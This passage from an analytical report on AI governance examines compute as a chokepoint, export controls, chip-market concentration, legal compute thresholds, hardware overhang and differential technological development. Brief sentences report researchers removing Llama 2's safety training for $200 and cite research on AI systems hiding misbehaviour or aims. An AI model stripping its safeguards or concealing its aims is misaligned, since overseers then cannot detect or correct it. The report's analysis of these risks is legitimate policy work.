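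However, counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, enough to draw over 10 gigawatts. A separate Epoch AI estimate was that about 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. An analyst who treated the whole stock as frontier-training capacity would greatly overestimate that capacity.

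### Comparing eight inputs

Sastry and colleagues rated compute, data, algorithms, talent and trained models on the four properties. The table below keeps their ratings for chips, data, people and model weights. It splits algorithms into published and unpublished, and adds judgements of lithography machines and electricity on the same properties.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated | Who could withhold it |
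|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | high | high | high | high | designers, factories, cloud companies and their governments |
| EUV lithography machines | high | high | high | high | ASML and the governments it answers to |
| Training data | low | medium | medium | low | holders of private datasets |
| Published algorithms | low | low | medium | low | nobody |
| Unpublished methods | low | medium | low | medium | the company that developed them |
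| Model weights | low | medium | low | high | the developer, until it releases or loses them |
| Skilled people | medium | medium | low | medium | the people themselves, employers, visa officials |
| Electricity | high | high | high | low | the local utility and government |

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake. Electricity scores nearly as well as chips, but control over it is local. A government can use that control to regulate its own developers, but it is nearly useless against a rival abroad. The high rating for chips applies only to large numbers of them, because a single chip is easy to lose track of.

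The "medium" rating for excluding people from model weights is an average of two very different situations. A developer with good security can keep almost everybody out, but after a theft or a public release it can keep out almost nobody. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, since both are hard to produce and governments can monitor them. The comparison is less useful for the model weights that chips produce, because weights can be copied easily and enriched uranium can't.

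Skilled people can withhold their own work. Google pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after its employees protested. Governments can subsidise education and grant or refuse visas, but civil liberties rightly limit how far they can monitor researchers or tell them where to work.

A government could leave all these inputs alone and punish harmful uses of finished models, which is how it treats most products. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules to play a part but doubt that they are enough for the most severe risks. Running one copy of a model takes so little hardware that regulators would struggle to find every copy, and criminals or foreign states could run stolen ones. The harm may also spread far beyond the place where the model runs. If somebody uses a model to design a pathogen, the design can still be used after the computer is shut down. These are strong reasons to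 pay attention to development, but they don't establish how much a government can achieve by controlling chips.

### Know-how and goods

The highest ratings in the table go to physical objects. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) argued that American officials worried too much about objects when deciding what to keep from communist countries. Its expert panel had separate groups for airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, and the electronics group included Gordon Moore of Intel. All four groups concluded that design and manufacturing know-how was vital and everything else was secondary.

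The panel reasoned that a country gains more from learning how to make a product than from buying it, because it can then supply itself and build on what it has learned. Nobody can take that knowledge back. The panel ranked 17 ways technology moves between countries. The most effective were turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, followed by licences with extensive teaching and joint ventures. Plain product sales, sales brochures and trade exhibits came near the bottom. The panel also thought that taking a product apart rarely revealed how its maker currently produced it.

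The Defense Science Board panel admitted that the ranking was arbitrary, but the four groups agreed closely on it. Many members were executives of companies that sold such products, so they had an obvious interest in freer sales. But they also recommended tight control of licences and joint ventures, which the same companies might have liked to sell.

The panel made exceptions for some goods. It wanted to control "keystone" equipment, the special machine that completes an otherwise general-purpose production line. An EUV machine nearly fits this description, although a modern chip factory has other specialised equipment too. The panel also wanted officials to judge a finished product by what it could do and give less weight to the buyer's promises about its use.

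How well the argument applies to AI depends on what the controller wants to prevent. Someone who wants to stop a rival from making advanced chips should worry about the engineers at TSMC and ASML who could teach the rival how. But a rival can train a model next year on chips it doesn't know how to make, so a short-term strategy has to include the chips themselves. The panel's test of what a product can do would allow this. NNCTA's *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment* cites the 1976 argument and observes that most lists of critical technologies still focus on products and technologies. Know-how is harder to list because it is spread across thousands of small details that a company's staff may never have written down.

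### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, on which gallium scored near 9,800, is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier gives a score of 10,000. Shares of 90, 5 and 5 give 8,100 + 25 + 25, or 8,150, and ten equal suppliers give ten times 100, or 1,000.

Squaring the shares makes the largest supplier count for most of the total. If three companies have shares of 90, 5 and 5 percent, the two small ones contribute only 50 of the index's 8,150 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index, which is about 1.2 in this example.

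The estimated shares below for EUV machines, AI chips and the most advanced fabrication come from IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a think-tank article. Figures for all foundries, which are companies that make chips to other companies' designs, come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) gives the wider figure for fabrication.

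| Market | Shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML 100 | 10,000 |
| Most advanced logic fabrication | TSMC 90, others 10 | 8,100–8,200 |
| All foundry work, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5, Samsung 5.9, SMIC 5.4, UMC 3.9, GlobalFoundries 3.2, others 9.1 | about 5,350 |
| A wider chip-manufacturing market, 2026 forecast | TSMC 44, others 56 | at least 1,936 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia 80–95, others 5–20 | 6,400–9,050 |

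TSMC's share ranges from 44% to 90% across three rows because analysts define the market differently. Zeng includes companies that manufacture their own designs, while TrendForce counts all foundry work, including simple chips for televisions and laptops. Each definition is valid, but a developer of AI chips can't use a factory equipped for television parts, so the relevant row for AI strategy is the one for the most advanced fabrication.

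The range for chip design is wide because Nvidia's share is uncertain, and the estimate may already be out of date. When IAPS published it, Google rented out its AI chips but didn't sell them. Epoch AI describes sales of those chips in 2026 to outside customers such as Anthropic, and its *Data Insights* puts third-quarter shipments at 2 million H100 equivalents. If Nvidia's share fell to 65%, with Google at 25% and two others at 5% each, the index would be 4,900, well below the bottom of the range.

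### Replacement time, jurisdiction and stocks

Leading suppliers in two markets with the same concentration index can have very different amounts of power. Gallium production and EUV lithography both score close to 10,000, but a country that lost its gallium supply could build a refinery, while EUV machines took decades to develop. Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that other equipment could make high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. So even the strongest chokepoint in the chain might only delay a rival and raise its costs.

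Replacement time depends on whether anyone else has the technology and has room for new customers. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both reached the market before TSMC, in early 2026, with devices made by "2nm" processes, the newest generation of chip manufacturing. TSMC's customers could therefore switch suppliers in principle. But Samsung's foundry revenue would have to grow about twelvefold to match TSMC's, and no company builds that many factories quickly. An analyst should ask for replacement time in years, with separate estimates for a small customer and for the whole market.

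Jurisdiction matters because the index treats each company as independent, and a government may have authority over several of them. Counting TSMC and UMC, which are both Taiwanese, as one supplier raises the foundry index from about 5,350 to about 5,900. A US panel quoted in PRI's *Technology* (2009) concluded that restrictions by the United States alone can work only where it is the sole supplier or overwhelmingly dominant. By that standard, the United States can't control chip fabrication alone, since the largest American company in TrendForce's top ten has 3.2% of the market. It needs cooperation from Taiwan on factories and from the Netherlands on lithography machines. It is in a stronger position to control how chips are used, because it hosts about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, according to an estimate that IAPS cites.

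A buyer's existing stock of an input determines how soon a cut-off takes effect. AI chips last for several years, so a buyer who loses its supplier today still has the chips it already bought. Suppose a country with 15% of the world's AI compute lost every outside supplier and made no chips itself. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, the country's share would fall to 6% after one year and 2.4% after two. Its existing models would run as well as before, but it would struggle to keep up with larger training runs.

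Lithography machines lose their value even more slowly, because each one keeps making new chips. The supplier keeps some leverage if the machines need its spare parts and engineers, and the 1976 panel listed products that came with sophisticated maintenance know-how among the exports to control. Electricity is at the other extreme, because a data centre that loses its connection must immediately rely on whatever generators and batteries it has.

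### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers rely on compute being measurable when they write rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of it. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The American executive order of 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until its repeal. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because these might help somebody design a weapon even if they were trained with much less compute.

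Such a line is useful because a developer can work out before training starts which side its model will fall on. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European line and below the old American one. A regulator can check the developer's estimate against the hardware used. At a realistic 30% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

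These thresholds are meant to leave small developers alone. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that buying 10²⁶ operations from a cloud company would cost at least $100 million, though their stated assumptions, including a price of $5.60 per chip-hour, give about $520 million. Either figure is too high for a university laboratory to cross the threshold by accident.

Better algorithms gradually make a fixed compute threshold less useful. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency improves threefold each year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 4% of the original compute. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) uses an eight-month halving time for the compute required, which gives 4.4 × 10²³. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the figure would be 10²².

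Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50 times the European threshold. A single threshold can't track both the frontier and a particular dangerous ability for long. Lawmakers would have to raise it about fivefold a year to cover only frontier models, but lower it threefold a year to cover every model with that ability. Lowering it that fast would soon subject hobbyists to regulation.

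Whether a threshold should rise over time or stay fixed depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the risk comes from a model being ahead of all others, for example because nobody has defences against a new ability yet, a rising threshold makes sense. But if a certain level of skill at designing pathogens is dangerous whoever has it, models with that skill will eventually fall below a rising threshold. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. Thresholds are most useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and regulators can then test what those models do.

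### Objections to governing AI through compute

Small models can be dangerous too. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans after training with less than 10²³ operations. Researchers also removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for $200, using one chip. No plausible control on large data centres would have affected either project. Sastry and colleagues accept this but argue that compute controls suit risks from a small number of very large general models, while small models need other policies. They add that the large models will usually reach a new ability first, which gives society some time to prepare. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold each year, one that needed 10²⁶ operations will need only 10²³ after about six years. If it falls tenfold each year, that will take three years. Either is enough time to build some defences,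 provided that somebody notices the danger in the large model and starts work.

**More of the compute goes into running models.** A training threshold ignores the compute a model uses to answer. Users can get better results from a small model by having it produce many answers and choosing the best, so two models on the same side of the threshold may differ greatly in what they can do. This weakens thresholds more than control over chips. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of AI researchers, takes large data centres as training does, and a government that can count the chips can limit both. But it can't do much about one person who needs a few dangerous answers. Regulators could try to add inference to the threshold, but they would have to decide whose inference to count and over what period, while training has a clear end.

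**Developers can spread training over many sites.** The 2023 executive order defined a reportable computing cluster as one housed in a single data centre, a definition that would make little sense for a run spread across several. Sastry and colleagues reply that the developer would still need a very large number of chips. Spreading them out would hamper a registry that tracks chips from factory to owner less than one that relies on satellite pictures, and a rule could add up all the computing each customer uses. The objection is much stronger if people can train advanced models on ordinary gaming hardware, because governments would then have to track millions of household computers. Sastry and colleagues called such training technically infeasible in 2024 but saw no fundamental reason why it would remain so.

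**Rivals can learn from a model's outputs.** AI models are a partial exception to the 1976 panel's view that studying a finished product seldom teaches anyone how to make it, because a model's answers can be used to train another model. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, with roughly the same performance. CNAS reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how, either by training on o1's outputs or through informal conversations at Silicon Valley parties. It cites only a post on X and a statement by the White House's AI adviser, so this remains a suspicion.

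A company can make copying harder by checking its customers and limiting how much they use, but it can't sell answers and also keep them secret. The reply is that copying helps a follower match an ability that already exists, but the follower needs its own compute to go further or to serve many users. This is much more reassuring to a government that wants to stay ahead than to someone who thinks the existing model is already too dangerous to spread.

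Sastry and colleagues worry that monitoring could expose private or commercial information, and that officials or well-connected companies could use control over compute to entrench themselves. Their main safeguard is limiting the rules to industrial quantities of AI chips. In 2022, high-end data-centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 of all chips made, so governments could leave almost all computing unregulated. This limit protects household privacy fairly well, but it does less to prevent concentrated power, because a government needs control over only that small fraction to decide who may build the most advanced AI.

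**Restrictions push rivals to build their own supply.** A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make them, and if it succeeds, every future restriction would be weaker. According to CNAS, China is investing close to $100 billion in its semiconductor industry through a state fund, and even some American allies want computing that doesn't depend on the United States. Sastry and colleagues agree that restrictions could eventually lead to a completely separate supply chain. IAPS quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who adds that scarcity has led Chinese companies to develop more efficient training methods, which they will still have when they get better chips.

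IAPS answers that if scarcity were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on imported AI chips and companies would be selling theirs off. That is a good answer to the claim that a rival is better off with fewer chips, but it doesn't address the more modest claim that restrictions end a rival's need for imports sooner. China might also have built its own industry without restrictions, in which case the controlling country loses some sales but little future leverage by imposing them.

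An analyst can compare the two effects by estimating how many years a restriction delays the rival and how many years sooner it leads to an independent supply. The 1976 panel assumed that any technological lead would shrink as knowledge spread, and wanted controls to preserve it for a useful period. In late 2026 China's independent supply was still limited. SMIC's share of the foundry market is poor evidence about advanced AI chips. It was close to Samsung's, but TrendForce attributes SMIC's growth largely to orders for PCs, laptops and other consumer goods. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia is better evidence because it runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and it has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

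## Asking whether faster progress would help or harm

Suppose a government could double the rate at which chips improve. The extra compute would let researchers run more safety experiments, but it would also bring dangerous AI systems closer. People can agree that chips matter a great deal to AI and still disagree about whether the government should do it. An analyst who has measured a technology's contribution and scarcity, and identified who controls it, knows how large its effect could be and who could influence it. The analyst still doesn't know whether faster progress would lower or raise the risk of disaster.

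### The order in which technologies arrive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies, above all those that raise the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and speeding up technologies that reduce such risks. He called this principle differential technological development, a term that Nielsen (2024) traces to a paper Bostrom wrote in 2002. The practice may be much older. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes how the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China developed defensive warfare and taught it to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

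Bostrom argues that it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then. This is his reply to the usual objection that somebody will build any feasible technology anyway. He is willing to grant that humanity will eventually gain every important capability if research continues. He also notes that scientists often call it futile to cut research funding but almost never say the same about increasing it.

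His main example compares superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with nanotechnology that builds machines from individual molecules. A well-built superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology, but not the other way around. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 10%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, and the total is 28%. But if the extra years before superintelligence let researchers cut its risk to 10%, the total falls to 19%, which makes it slightly safer for nanotechnology to come first.

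Bostrom expected the risk from superintelligence to decline over several decades as researchers learned to control it. But a longer wait also means more exposure to other dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear war. If those dangers came to 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from superintelligence by more than that. Bostrom judged the yearly danger to be low.

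Kenzi Amodei questioned that judgement in *Superintelligence 27*, a post for a reading group on the book. Astronomers see no sign of civilisations spreading through space, which suggests that something usually stops them. A runaway superintelligence probably isn't the explanation, since it would spread visibly too, so other dangers may be worse than they look. This is weak evidence for hurrying, because the obstacle could just as well be a rare step already behind us, such as the origin of life.

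The answer also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom mostly reasons as though future people matter as much as present ones. Someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to hurry, because nearly all of them will die within a century unless technology extends their lives. The reading-group post adds that this reason weakens once people alive today have a fair chance of living to see life extension, because they would then lose much more in a catastrophe.

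### Faster computer hardware

Bostrom tentatively concluded that faster progress in hardware was undesirable, because it leaves less time to learn how to control machine intelligence before it arrives and lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they are building. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* gives an extreme example in AIXI, a design for an agent that would be superintelligent given a physically impossible amount of computing power. Nobody would need further insight to build it, and it would probably destroy the world.

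The concern about brute force has held up well, since developers now get much of their progress from larger training runs and still need special research to find out how the resulting models work. His concern that cheap hardware would help small projects catch up with large ones, which might be more careful, looks weaker. Chips have become cheaper, but the largest developers have raised their spending so quickly that small projects cannot match their biggest training runs.

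Bostrom acknowledged that computers had helped people communicate and reason about risks, but thought existing hardware was already good enough for most of that. Amodei replied that someone in the 1800s could have made the same mistake about machines in general. Bostrom also doubted that anyone had much influence over the pace of hardware progress. He still thought it was worth working out whether faster hardware progress would help or harm, because the answer might settle the same question about something people can influence.

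### The argument from hardware overhang

Bostrom also worried about a hardware overhang, in which more computing power exists than the first very capable AI needs. If that AI needed 1% of the available chips, its owner could soon run a hundred copies, and society would have little time to react.

Some people concluded that developers should race ahead so that the smartest systems always use most of the world's chips, leaving no backlog of unused ones. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this a pretty bad argument and says that racing would be suicidal while researchers are so far from knowing how to make AI safe. Avoiding a sudden jump in AI capabilities does little good if gradual progress leads to the same danger sooner.

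A more common version is an argument against pauses. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* considers a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, and when it ends developers use the better chips all at once, so capabilities jump back to their old trend. The post finds no precedents in other technologies. A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that AI may be different because its bottleneck may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, describes how fast the World Wide Web spread once its ingredients were in place. But nobody had banned the Web, so its history is weak evidence about what happens when a ban ends.

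At the growth rates given earlier, a developer that returned to the trend immediately after a five-year ban would have to spend about 425 times as much on its first run as on its last run before the ban. Without the ban, fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied the largest run by 3,125. Performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so the same budget would buy only about 7.3 times as much compute after five years. Most of the growth comes from spending, and a pause doesn't automatically build up money to spend later. Epoch AI also doubts that investors would pay for a sudden leap. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion, with very uncertain returns.

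A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* expected a billion dollars to buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause, assuming three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last. If chips improved by 49% a year instead, the same money would buy only 3.3 times as much.

The overhang would be larger if companies kept buying chips to serve users during the ban, because they could switch those chips to training afterwards. A ban that also limited chip production would avoid much of this. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises the further question of whether a developer that resumes training would catch up with the old trend or grow at the old rate from a lower starting point. If it didn't catch up at all, it would stay behind the old trend by the full length of the delay.

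Even if progress fully caught up after a pause, that wouldn't show that the pause did harm. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* criticizes people for often failing to say whether they think an overhang makes a pause harmful or merely less helpful than it seems. To show harm, they would have to argue that the faster growth afterwards reduces safety by more than researchers improved it in the extra years.

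### Whole brain emulation

Bostrom's other main case was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. An emulation might be safer than other machine intelligence because people have long experience with human minds, because it might inherit human motives, and because it might lead to a slower takeover of intellectual work by machines. Bostrom doubted all three reasons. Nobody knows how a human mind would behave after engineers modified it, humans can be cruel and selfish, and it isn't clear why emulations would slow the takeover.

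Trying to build emulations might also teach engineers enough about the brain to make neuromorphic AI first. Neuromorphic AI borrows some features of the brain without copying a particular person's mind. It wouldn't have human motives by default, and its builders might not understand it well. Bostrom called this kind of link between technologies a technology coupling. Before speeding up a technology, an analyst should ask what people are likely to build on the way to it and right after it.

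Emulation wouldn't remove the need to deal with AI either. AI would still be the more powerful technology, so people would face two dangerous transitions. Suppose emulation carries a 10% risk and going straight to AI carries 30%. Emulation first is safer only if it cuts the later risk from AI to below about 22%. That might be possible. Bostrom imagined careful emulations that ran 100,000 times faster than a biological brain and had a six-month lead over their rivals, which would give them 50,000 years of thinking time to work on AI safety.

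He favoured promoting emulation only for someone who was very pessimistic about people controlling AI, wasn't too worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. In 2014 he thought emulation was at least 15 or 20 years away. Developers have since built highly capable AI without it, so the two now look much less likely to arrive together. Emulation therefore ranks low today as a technology to speed up, though it would also have ranked low if judged by how much it contributes to current AI.

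### Safety, defence and substitutes

Under Bostrom's principle, people should favour risk-reducing technologies, but it includes no method for recognising them. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) classifies technologies by their effect on risk. Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the risky technology, and substitutes, such as solar panels, give similar benefits with less risk. In AI, a method for making a model refuse to help with weapons is a safety technology, while a vaccine against a pathogen designed with the model is a defensive technology.

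To use the approach, someone must be able to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. The original *Differential technology development* (2022) presented the idea as a principle of responsible innovation that could be useful even after a harmful technology had spread. The revised abstract makes a more modest and more defensible claim, calling the idea one lens for generating options that people should then examine more broadly.

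Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours technologies that make defence easier, with the added condition that they don't give more control to a central authority. He calls this approach defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months. Air filtering is already widespread, and only 60% of people need to follow the basic advice to wear a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus in the air and stay home if they test positive. Nobody has to trust a government to choose the right response, which matters to Buterin because governments can themselves be dangerous.

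Buterin takes seriously the objection that there may not be time to build the defences he favours. If general AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people can't build them all first and will also have to slow the dangerous work. He would start with legal liability for harm. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its own army.

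Buterin regards the pause as temporary because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. For training, five years may be too short. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and chips improve by 49% a year, the hardware needed falls about 1,800-fold in five years, but replacing 100,000 chips with one requires a 100,000-fold drop. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, the hardware needed falls about 730,000-fold, which could be enough. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which nobody has measured well.

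### Candidates that a capability test misses

Asking whether faster progress would help or harm brings in several candidates, such as air filters, that a search for technologies that make AI more capable would miss.

| Technology | How it could lower risk | How it could raise risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tools | reveal dangerous aims in a model | help developers build stronger models |
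| Chips that verify agreements | let rivals check that each other's training has stopped | give officials or hackers a way to shut down computers |
| Tools that find software flaws | let defenders fix them | let attackers use them |
| Air filtering and virus detection | slow an epidemic whatever its origin | few obvious ways |
| Surveillance | catches people preparing an attack | helps a government suppress opposition |

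Interpretability would matter most if models learned to hide their aims. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites research from 2024 and 2025 on AI systems hiding misbehaviour, and warns that this could make it hard to tell whether safety is improving. Testing a model's internals could help, but developers would first need evidence that such a test can detect deception they didn't already know about.

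Proposals for hardware to verify agreements were further along than working systems. In January 2025, there were concrete plans for registering AI hardware and verifying its location, which Buterin cited, but his weekly signatures were still a design idea. The 2025 proposal for a treaty on superintelligence relied on monitoring chip production, which doesn't require new chips. Special hardware would matter more for checking how the chips are used afterwards. This hardware doesn't make models more capable, but two governments that don't trust each other may need it to agree on a pause.

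### When the sign is uncertain

For many technologies, analysts can't rule out either help or harm, so they have to assign a probability to each. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an advance would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and a 40% chance that it would raise the risk by 2 points. The expected change in risk is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, a rise of 0.2 points. Someone who had to choose now should leave the technology alone, even though the advance would probably lower the risk.

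Now suppose that researchers could first learn whether faster progress would help or harm. They would speed up the technology only if it was going to help, which gives a 60% chance of a 1-point reduction. The expected gain over leaving it alone is 0.6 points, three times the 0.2-point expected effect that made the technology look minor.

Research is worth less when a technology's effect is easier to predict. If the chance of helping were 95%, with the same possible effects, speeding up the technology would lower risk by an expected 0.85 points. Research would help only by avoiding the 5% chance of a 2-point rise, so it would be worth 0.1 points. A funder might therefore spend more on studying a doubtful technology than one that is almost certainly good.

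Real research can give the wrong answer. If a study had an 80% chance of correctly identifying whether faster progress would help or harm, whichever was true, acting on its result would be worth 0.32 points. At 60% accuracy, the value would fall to 0.04, and below about 57% the study would be useless, because a wrong "go ahead" does twice as much harm as a right one does good.

Sometimes the only way to learn whether faster progress would help or harm is to use the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by waiting and by scaling it up. Scaling up teaches the company more but can't be undone, while waiting delays the benefits. The company also gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or bears less of the harm if it turns out badly. The paper proves that a regulator gets the best guaranteed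 result by capping how far the technology can grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The cap works whatever the company privately knows. A company that chooses to go more slowly than the cap allows does so because it may soon learn something that would make it glad it waited, and society gains from that caution too. However, the model has only one company and doesn't include a foreign rival that ignores the cap.

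### Rivals, dual uses and limited influence

Competition greatly weakens the case for holding back alone. If a developer with a six-month lead stops for two years, it delays the technology by about six months and loses its lead. Bostrom describes a simple race in which all teams are equally able and the one that spends least on safety wins, so every team spends nothing. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) warns that a nation that innovates too slowly may lose the economic and security advantages of moving first. Buterin accepts that some restraint has worked, as with nuclear weapons, but thinks it can't last forever because whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead. Speeding up defences avoids this problem, since a rival that copies a vaccine or a safety method usually makes everyone safer.

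*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence because defenders would need an adequate answer to every weapon of mass destruction, and some future weapons may be much easier to make than to stop. This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone, but air filters would still be worth having even if they stopped only one kind of attack.

Many technologies also serve both attackers and defenders. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether "defensive" should mean a technology that can be used only for defense. Hardly anything would pass that test. A tool that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, so whether it helps or harms overall depends on who gets it and how quickly they can repair what they find. An analyst may do better to rate a plan for releasing the tool, such as giving it to the owners of critical software a few months early, than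 to rate the tool itself.

Influence over research is often slight. Sandberg concludes from past bans that a ban tends to work when the technology needs large and visible facilities, few people want it, and one body can make and enforce the decision. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and banning human cloning was easy because hardly anyone wanted it. But US export controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because people could easily copy the code. Frontier training needs large facilities, but many companies and governments want it, and no single body controls them all. The expected-effect calculation should allow for this limited influence. If a foundation could change the outcome in only 5% of cases, learning whether faster progress would help or harm would be worth 0.03 points to it instead of 0.6.

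Work that advances safety can also advance capability, and its net effect then depends on how much it speeds up each. Suppose researchers need ten more years to make advanced AI safe and developers need eight to build it. A tool that made both groups 20% faster would cut these times to 8.3 and 6.7 years, so safety would still come too late. If the tool made safety research 50% faster and AI development only 10% faster, safety would take 6.7 years and advanced AI 7.3, so safety would come first.

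Bostrom thought greater intelligence would help safety more than capability, because controlling a superintelligence calls for foresight and theory, while building one involves more trial and error. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests automated research could instead help capability more, since progress in safety is harder to measure and so may be harder to speed up. The newer argument fits current AI better. An AI system can try thousands of changes to a model and keep those that raise its test scores, but it can't do the same for honesty without a test that a dishonest model would fail.

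## Combining the judgements into a ranking

An analyst who has judged contribution, scarcity, control and risk separately still has to rank the technologies. SCSP chose not to combine its scores into one, but *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) proposes a rule. The two international relations scholars wrote it for a great power that competes with others and wants to know which goods and technologies need attention from its highest officials.

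### The formula

Ding and Dafoe multiply three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's usefulness to the economy or the armed forces. Freight transport scores higher than high-end fashion because it does more for economic growth.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Firms do too little basic research, for example, because other firms get much of the benefit for free. Ding and Dafoe also apply the idea to armed services, since a navy that develops a good radar has little reason to help the air force use it. An asset scores high on this factor if firms and services pursuing their own interests will handle it badly from the nation's point of view.

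The nationalization factor measures how far the externality helps or hurts one nation and leaves its rivals unaffected. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with governments taking over companies. Medical discoveries benefit many people besides the discoverers, but they soon reach rival countries too, so they score low. Ding and Dafoe add that such research may still deserve public support, even though it does little to change which country is ahead.

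Many important things fail this test. Infantry platoons depend on the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it needs no special attention from a head of government. A new brewing technique might give its first users a lasting advantage, but beer has little effect on national power. Even nuclear weapons could score low on externality in a country whose government already accounts for all their effects. In this theory, an asset is strategic only if people below the head of government will neglect or mishandle it, however important it is.

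### Cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics.

The cumulative logic covers assets that are hard for newcomers to produce because early producers already have experience, scale or customers. Private firms invest too little in these assets because the barriers are high and the returns are slow. Aircraft engines are the main example. China's defence firms still trail the leading engine makers, despite government help, because research is expensive and experience takes a long time to build. Stealth fighters are a stronger case. The knowledge of how to make them is spread across whole organisations, so a rival can't get it by buying licences, stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers.

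The infrastructure logic covers assets that improve the rest of the economy or the military in ways their makers can't charge for. American railways between 1850 and 1890 let workers move to new jobs, factories produce on a larger scale and farmers sell perishable food far away. These benefits can be lost when nobody coordinates the use of a technology. In the 1930s Germany had better radar than Britain, but its navy kept its radar work secret from the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected British bombers on their way to attack, but no German fighters took off to intercept them. Britain had built its radar into an air defence system with standard reports on the number and course of enemy aircraft.

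The dependency logic covers essential goods with few suppliers and few substitutes, which an adversary could cut off. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. The British naval blockade stopped those imports. Individual German buyers had too little reason to prepare for this, because most of the damage would fall on the country as a whole. Germany might have lost the war much sooner if its chemists hadn't found a way to make synthetic nitrogen.

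Oil fits all three logics. A few large companies dominate the industry (cumulative), oil improves transport and machinery throughout an economy and its armed forces (infrastructure), and countries burn so much of it that they can't easily store enough to outlast an embargo (dependency). Japan got 80% of its oil from the United States before the American embargo of 1941, which had devastating effects on its military. The logics can also conflict. When Winston Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, he could expect faster ships with a longer range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries.

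Ding and Dafoe illustrate each logic with an asset that passes every test and two that don't:

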